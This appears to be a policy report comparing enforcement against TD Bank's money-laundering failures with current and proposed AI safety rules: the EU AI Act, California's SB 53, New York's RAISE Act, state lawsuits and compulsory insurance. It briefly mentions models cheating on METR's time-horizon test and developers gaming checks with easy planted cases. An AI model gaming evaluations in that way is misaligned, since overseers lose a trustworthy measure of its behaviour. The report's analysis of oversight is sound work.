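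The news of the fine reached the right people, and they understood what the other bank had done wrong. But they apparently compared its conduct with TD's procedures instead of with what TD's staff had done. Anyone on the committee could have found the problem by asking for the date and results of the latest test. An AI company can ask for the same information about its own checks whenever a competitor gets into trouble.

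Regulators have continued to issue fines since TD's. In October 2026 federal regulators fined American Express $350 million over findings that included alleged failures to detect and report $13 billion in potentially illicit activity, according to Law360's *Amex Fined $350M Over Anti-Money Laundering Lapses*. The alleged failures span roughly a decade, most of it before TD's guilty plea, so the case provides little evidence about whether TD's much larger penalty has deterred anyone.

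### Limits on growth

Unlike a fine, an asset cap costs a bank more the longer it takes to fix its failures. The OCC's consent order with TD limits the assets of its two US banks to their level on 30 September 2024, $434 billion. The cap stays until TD has complied with the whole order and the OCC ends it. If TD misses the deadline in its approved plan, the OCC can make the banks cut their assets by up to 7%, and by up to another 7% in each further year. Three 7% cuts would reduce their assets by about 20% (0.93³ ≈ 0.80).

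TD responded by voluntarily shrinking its US assets, selling securities and winding down less attractive loans to make room for more profitable ones. American Banker's *TD Bank has shrunk U.S. assets by $48B since asset cap* reports that TD expected to lose about $1.5 billion on this restructuring but earn better returns afterwards. By the end of October 2025, its US assets had fallen to $382 billion, leaving room to grow by almost 14% before reaching the cap. At 4% a year, that growth would take more than three years.

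The cap was therefore expensive at first but now constrains TD less. By August 2026 TD's US profits were growing rapidly and it planned to open 100 new American branches, according to *For TD Bank, US is source of both profits and headaches* (Place, 2026). TD still needs the OCC's permission for each branch. Its chief executive said on 3 December that he was confident the bank would complete its planned repairs in 2027, so the cap almost certainly still applies.

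Meanwhile, TD is cutting costs again. In September 2025 it set a group-wide target of C$2 billion to C$2.5 billion in annual savings, which it has since exceeded, partly by using fewer outside suppliers. Nothing suggests that these savings come from its AML controls, and repair costs should fall once the one-off work is complete. But TD's examiners have good reason to check whether the bank can run the repaired controls on next year's smaller budget.

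Wells Fargo's cap lasted much longer. In February 2018 the Federal Reserve limited the bank to its size at the end of 2017, about $1.95 trillion, after employees had opened millions of accounts without customers' permission. The Federal Reserve (2025) removed the limit in June 2025, after the bank had improved its governance and risk management and an outside party had reviewed the changes. The bank also had to show that the improvements made the programme effective, which is a good safeguard against changes that are adopted but don't work. The Federal Reserve (2026) ended the rest of the action only in March 2026, after two outside reviews.

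Wells Fargo met the required standard only after seven years, and the cap was just one of several pressures on it. Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, credited its management, its board and strict supervision, and warned that all three would have to continue (Reg Report's *Fed removes growth restriction on Wells Fargo* (2025)). Citibank, which had no such cap, was still struggling with its promised reforms four years after a $400 million penalty, and regulators fined it about $137 million more in 2024 (Radical Compliance's *TD Bank* (2024)). Two or three banks are too few to tell whether a cap speeds up repairs.

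Regulators also need to explain why they choose a measure as severe as an asset cap. According to American Banker's *TD Bank settlement shows that asset caps are here to stay*, some observers were frustrated that the OCC had documented so little of what it did before imposing TD's cap. Other banks can learn more from a cap if they know which warnings came first.

If an AI developer has neglected its monitoring, a regulator could similarly stop it from adding customers or launching more capable models until a random sample of sessions shows that the monitoring works. Existing customers would keep their service, and each month of delay would cost the developer money.

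### Conditions on dividends and new products

The OCC's order also requires TD's board to certify in writing that it has allocated appropriate staff and resources to the repairs before the US bank pays a dividend, buys back shares or makes any other payment to its owners. The OCC must receive the certificate at least 30 days before the payment. In it, the board must describe and justify current spending, report the progress so far, say whether the bank expects to spend more or less, and identify the source of the money for the payment.

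The Federal Reserve added a similar condition at group level, according to BankersOnline. The Fed also told TD to move the parts of its AML programme that handle compliance with US law to the United States. The global AML group in Canada, which had set the American budget, had been harder for US regulators to supervise.

These conditions directly address the cause of TD's failure. Under the flat cost paradigm, money the bank didn't spend on checks was available for other purposes, including payments to its owners. Now the directors have to justify the spending on checks before every payment to the owners. A director who knowingly signs a false statement to a bank regulator risks prosecution.

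The certificates are confidential, so it is still unclear how well this works. TD's Canadian parent raised its own dividend in December 2026, so the conditions have evidently not stopped the group from rewarding shareholders. The word "appropriate" also gives the board wide discretion. The certificate would be harder to sign carelessly if it had to include the bank's coverage, its backlog and its latest below-threshold results.

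The order also addresses the gap in monitoring that opened when TD launched Zelle. TD can't add any product without the OCC's permission until the OCC accepts TD's improved procedures for judging new products. After that, TD needs permission for products with a medium or high laundering risk, and it must first make sure it has adequate controls. This rule would have stopped TD from running Zelle for years while it looked for money to monitor it.

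### Compliance monitors

TD's agreement with the Justice Department also requires a compliance monitor for three years (IRS's *TD Bank pleads guilty to Bank Secrecy Act and money laundering conspiracy* (2024)), and its agreement with FinCEN requires one for four years. Both agencies chose Guidepost Solutions about four months after the guilty plea, according to Compliance Week's *Regs name TD Bank’s compliance monitor*. The monitor also oversees a search of old transactions for suspicious activity that TD failed to report.

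The OCC separately requires TD to hire an independent consultant to examine the whole AML programme. TD proposes the consultant, but the OCC can object to the choice, the scope of the work or the contract. The consultant must send its final report to TD's board and the OCC at the same time, and the OCC can demand the working papers. This is a sensible response to cases like Deloitte's, because if a bank persuades its consultant to remove a recommendation, the OCC may find evidence of it in the drafts.

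A monitor may find that a bank's progress is slow but be unable to speed it up. In 2012 HSBC agreed to have a monitor for five years. Prosecutors told a court in 2015 that the monitor considered the bank's progress too slow, but the agreement ended on schedule in December 2017. The public never saw the full findings because an appeals court ruled that year that the monitor's report could stay secret. Publishing the full report could have shown criminals where the bank was still weak. A summary with figures for coverage and backlog would have carried much less risk and let outsiders judge whether the bank was ready for the agreement to end.

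### Penalties for individuals

Shareholders pay a company's fine, often years after the managers who caused it have collected their bonuses. Regulators can try to correct this by penalising the managers, but rarely do.

In 2020 FinCEN fined Michael LaFontaine, the former chief operational risk officer of U.S. Bancorp's bank, $450,000 for failing to prevent the violations during his tenure. The fine was large for one person but equaled only 0.07% of what the company paid. A fine like this probably influences other risk officers more than chief executives. It may also discourage good candidates from taking the job if they would be blamed for failures without controlling the budget. TD's American AML officer, for example, needed approval from superiors for every hire.

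The government brought no criminal charges against TD executives over the AML failures, according to Financial Services Perspectives (2024). TD took back some bonuses, including the chief executive's, and the Justice Department reduced the criminal fine by the same amount, about $2 million, or roughly 0.14%. Argentieri said when announcing the settlement that TD was the first company to commit to taking back further pay after settling.

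In July 2026 two former mid-level TD employees received prison sentences for helping to move nearly half a billion dollars through accounts at the bank (Ni (2026), in *Ex-TD Bank employees sentenced in money-laundering scheme*). They deserved punishment more clearly than an executive who postponed a software project, because they had dealt directly with the launderers. But a branch employee can't underfund a monitoring programme, and the executives who did so lost at most part of their pay.

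FinCEN has since tried a more promising approach, imposing for the first time a review of how far individual employees took part in certain conduct or failed to report it to their superiors. If regulators use such reviews to decide whose bonuses the bank must recover, they could penalize managers whose decisions were harmful but not criminal.

### Supervisors who did not act

All of these measures depend on a regulator that notices a problem and insists on a fix. The Senate's 2012 report on HSBC, *U.S. Vulnerabilities to Money Laundering, Drugs, and Terrorist Financing*, found that over about five years, OCC examiners raised at least 83 AML matters that required the attention of the US bank's board. The OCC took no formal or informal enforcement action on them until 2010.

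The Senate's investigators found several reasons. The OCC treated money-laundering controls as a consumer compliance issue instead of a safety and soundness issue, so poor controls had less effect on the bank's main rating. Examiners reviewed narrow parts of the programme one at a time, and recorded weaknesses as matters for attention when they could have cited violations of the law. Each weakness looked manageable alone, and a bank that had just fixed one could point to progress.

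The OCC was similarly slow with TD. It had criticised the bank's monitoring since 2013 but imposed the cap only in October 2024. TD bears much of the blame, because it kept promising scenarios that it never introduced, but examiners could have asked to see one working.

There is good evidence that supervision can reduce risk. The Federal Reserve supervises the largest banks in each of its districts more closely than the rest. A bank of a given size may be among the largest in one district but not in another, so *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2020) compares similar banks that received different amounts of supervision. The closely supervised banks held less risky loans and did better in downturns, without growing more slowly or earning less.

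Kandrac and Schlusche studied the opposite case in *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (2021). In 1983 the office that supervised savings institutions in Texas and four neighbouring states moved from Little Rock to Dallas, and many of its experienced staff did not move with it. The institutions it supervised then took more risks than similar ones elsewhere, and more of them failed. The law had not changed, but fewer people were available to apply it. Losing staff can weaken a supervisor just as it can weaken a bank's review team.

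Both studies measured financial risk, so they are only indirect evidence about AML controls or AI safety. Bad loans may be easier for examiners to spot than criminals a bank has missed, and a bank has its own reasons to avoid bad loans. Still, the studies make it hard to argue that supervision is useless or that it necessarily damages a business.

### Changes to US bank supervision since 2025

US regulators have recently moved towards lighter supervision. In October 2025 the Federal Reserve announced it would cut the supervision staff at its head office by about 30% by the end of 2026. The same month, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation proposed to reserve formal criticism mainly for practices that threaten a bank's finances or break the law.

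Under FinCEN's April 2026 proposal, once a bank had properly established its AML programme, regulators could take certain actions only for the most serious failures in carrying it out (FinCEN, 2026). The limit would cover FinCEN's own enforcement and significant supervisory action by the banking agencies (Debevoise's *From Check-the-Box to Effectiveness*, 2026). BDO points out that the relief for sound programmes comes with a stronger expectation that they work. The comment period closed on 9 June.

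FinCEN wants supervisors to focus on whether programmes find crime rather than on "mere technical compliance". That is a sound aim. The existing rules set no standard for effectiveness, so an examiner can criticise a missing signature more easily than a monitoring scenario that never raises an alert. If banks spent less time on harmless paperwork, they could give analysts more time to investigate.

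The limit on enforcement is riskier because hollowing-out usually begins with a small failure to carry out a well-designed programme, such as a threshold test that staff postpone until next year. An examiner could still raise such a failure, but formal action might have to wait until it had become significant or systemic. By then a bank may need thousands of new hires and several years to recover. TD's failures would easily have met the proposed standard by 2024, but it is less certain that they would have met it in 2014, when repairs would have been much cheaper.

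### What AI rules require

A rule can require an AI company to produce a document, achieve an outcome or commit resources. For example, it might require the company to publish a description of how it reviews alerts, to ensure its reviewers catch at least 90% of planted cases, or to have enough reviewers to read every urgent alert within two days.

A company with an ineffective check can still produce the document, as TD did. It would struggle to meet the other two requirements without repairing the check, although it could get around them by choosing easy planted cases or by hiring reviewers and telling them to hurry.

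| Rule | Document | Outcome | Resources | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, most capable models | Technical records, incident reports | Assess and reduce serious risks | Not specified | In force; fines possible since August |
| EU code of practice for these models | Safety framework, model reports | Risks acceptable by the developer's criteria | Staff, money, computing power, testing time | Voluntary |
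| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | Technical records, logs | Adequate accuracy and human oversight | Competent overseers with authority and support | Delayed |
| California's SB 53 | Safety framework, release and incident reports | Whatever the framework promises | Whatever the framework promises | In force since January |
| New York's RAISE Act | Similar to California's | Similar to California's | Similar to California's | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

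### The EU AI Act and its code of practice

Since August 2025 the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, including by red-teaming, and to assess and reduce serious risks. Developers must also report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The European Commission can demand documents, test a model itself and appoint independent experts to help. This gives the EU something like a bank examiner, provided it hires enough qualified people.

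In August 2026, the Commission gained the power to fine these developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with OpenAI's annualised revenue of about $40 billion, 3% would be $1.2 billion. The Commission has had this power for only a few months, so it is too early to tell whether it will fine a developer for neglecting a safety check.

The Act doesn't specify how much a developer has to spend on testing. The code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025 to help developers comply, is more specific about resources. Developers that sign it promise that their top management will check whether the people responsible for risk have adequate staff, money, information and computing power. They must also allow evaluation teams enough time, and the code gives at least 20 business days as an example of enough time for most evaluations.

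The code's rule about resources is the clearest that any AI developer has accepted. A developer that tested for only a week before a launch would find that hard to defend unless it could show that automation or earlier work justified the shorter time. The code gives 20 days only as an example, though, and 20 days with a usage cap may be less useful than five days without a cap. The code also requires outside evaluators in many cases, but the developer normally chooses them.

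OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Companies that don't sign still have to obey the Act, but they can propose other ways to comply. A regulator will then find it harder to say that a given budget is too small.

The EU has delayed its rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as software that helps to select job applicants or decide who gets a loan. These rules were due in August 2026. Most now apply from December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products from August 2028. Technical standards were not ready, and companies argued that they couldn't prepare for unfinished requirements.

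The delay matters because these rules deal with human review. A deployer will have to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Under the Act, providers will also have to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them remain aware of automation bias. A deployer whose reviewers approve 50 cases in ten seconds would find it hard to claim that it supports them properly. Until the rules apply, such a company in the EU may still face other laws, such as those on data protection.

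### California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with very large amounts of computing power. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and a report with each new frontier model. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to the appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

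SB 53 is stronger than a simple duty to publish because the state can penalise a developer for breaking its own framework. If the framework promises that reviewers will read every high-priority alert within an hour, the developer has to keep enough reviewers to do so. But the easiest way to avoid a penalty is to promise less, so the law also gives developers a reason to write vaguer commitments. Anthropic and other developers had already loosened some of theirs.

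The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which OpenAI earns in about 13 minutes. A developer that ignored many duties could owe more, and a public finding might hurt it more than the fine. But the penalty alone is too small to affect a decision about a review team that costs $10 million a year.

The whistleblower rules may do more to counter weakened safety checks. A developer can't retaliate against staff who handle safety risks for reporting a violation of SB 53 or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, update the person who made the report every month, and regularly inform officers and directors. Such a channel might have helped at Danske Bank, because reports would have reached directors as well as managers.

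The protection is narrow, however, because SB 53 counts a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. An analyst who reports that nobody reads the alerts about a model being used for fraud would probably have to rely on other employment laws for protection.

New York's RAISE Act follows much of California's approach but gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident. Its fines go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It lacks comparable whistleblower rules. It also creates an AI office within the Department of Financial Services, the regulator that penalised Block for its backlog. Staff there know which records reveal a backlog of alerts. That experience could be more useful than the difference between the two states' fines, if the office gets enough people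 and access to internal records.

### Congress and the courts

Members of Congress have proposed stronger federal rules. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would require the Department of Energy to run a testing programme for the most advanced models. A developer that deployed such a model without taking part would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day. Another bill, from Senator Chuck Grassley, would protect AI whistleblowers. Both bills will lapse if Congress does not pass them by early January 2027.

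The first bill comes much closer to an outcome requirement than the state laws, because someone other than the developer would see how the model behaves. But it focuses on the model, and a model can pass every test while the company that runs it neglects its alerts. The federal government may also limit what states can do. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that his administration considers harmful, to keep rules uniform and light.

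Several states have sued OpenAI. California sued in November 2026, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. Florida had sued in June and eight other attorneys general in October, alleging that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. OpenAI says it has industry-leading protections for young users. No court has decided whether the states' allegations are true.

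A lawsuit over harm can address the harm itself, regardless of what the company promised in a framework. It can also make internal records public. Most of what the public knows about neglected bank controls comes from legal proceedings, and the OpenAI cases could eventually reveal who asked for more monitoring and how the company responded. But courts act after the damage, and a settlement may keep the records sealed. A company that expects lawsuits may also write fewer candid memos.

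### The case for lighter rules

Some of the best arguments for lighter rules come from banking. TD was legally required to monitor transactions and had examiners, annual audits and a named officer, but it still left 92% of its transactions unchecked. Another mandatory document would not have helped. A short rule under which the bank was judged by a random sample of its transactions might have achieved more at lower cost.

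Detailed rules for AI could also write the wrong test into law. If a law had barred models with a time horizon above 100 hours, for example, whether it barred GPT-5.6 Sol would have depended almost entirely on how METR counted cheating. Developers must be able to replace a test when models learn to pass it without being safe, but a legislature may take years to change one.

Compliance also costs small companies a larger share of their revenue. If a rule requires ten specialists at $200,000 each, the total of $2 million is 0.005% of revenue for a company with $40 billion in revenue but 20% for one with $10 million. Large developers could then support strict rules partly because the rules keep competitors out. SB 53 largely avoids this problem with its revenue threshold, but a company below the threshold can still build a dangerous product.

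These are good reasons to require few documents and let companies choose their own methods, but weaker reasons to avoid inspection. If the law leaves the method to the company, skilled examiners with access to raw records have to check the results. A government that cuts both the rules and the examiners has to rely on the company's own account of the results.

### Compulsory insurance

Insurance could make some of this inspection profitable. An insurer that would have to pay for an accident has reason to examine the insured company's safety checks, charge more when they weaken and refuse cover when they are too poor.

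Suppose an insurer covers a developer against a $1 billion accident and estimates the chance of one at 1 in 200 each year. The expected loss is $5 million a year. The developer then proposes to save $3 million by halving its monitoring team, which the insurer estimates would raise the chance to 1 in 100. The premium would rise by at least $5 million, leaving the developer at least $2 million worse off. Without insurance, the developer's accounts would show only the $3 million saving.

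*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examines when this effect is likely to outweigh moral hazard, the tendency of insured companies to take less care because someone else pays. Insurance can help most when a company would otherwise ignore part of the harm it could cause. For example, a developer worth $10 billion that causes $100 billion in damage would go bankrupt and leave $90 billion unpaid, so it has too little reason to prevent the worst accidents. Overconfident founders and a race for customers make the problem worse.

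Competition between insurers might not stop cost pressure from weakening safety checks. Trout describes insurers that charged too little to win customers, or that encouraged box-checking and helped customers avoid liability by hiding information. Credit Suisse similarly required too little margin from Archegos. A broad requirement to buy insurance could produce many cheap policies and hardly any inspections.

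Trout therefore favours a narrow insurance requirement for a few major developers, covering only catastrophic risks that ordinary policies exclude. A single specialised insurer would provide the cover, ideally a mutual owned by the companies it insures. Each developer would then have a reason to object if another neglected its checks, because all of them would help pay for any resulting accident. The rule would ban pure captives, which are insurers that a company owns and uses only for itself.

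Setting the price is the hardest part. Car insurers have millions of past accidents to learn from, while an AI insurer would have to estimate the chance of a disaster that has never happened. In the example above, an insurer that couldn't tell a one-in-200 chance of disaster from a one-in-100 chance would have no basis for raising the premium. It could still base part of the price on what it can measure, such as coverage, the backlog and the share of planted cases that reviewers catch. The members of a mutual might also prefer low premiums to strict inspections, much as factories in Gujarat preferred cheap audits.

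Trout works for a company that sells AI insurance, though it didn't fund the research. His proposal is still worth testing on a small scale because it gives someone outside the developer a financial reason to look for weakened safety checks every year. A government could start by requiring insurance for one well-defined danger, such as cyberattacks by a developer's own AI agents during testing, and have independent evaluators recheck a random sample of the insurer's inspections.
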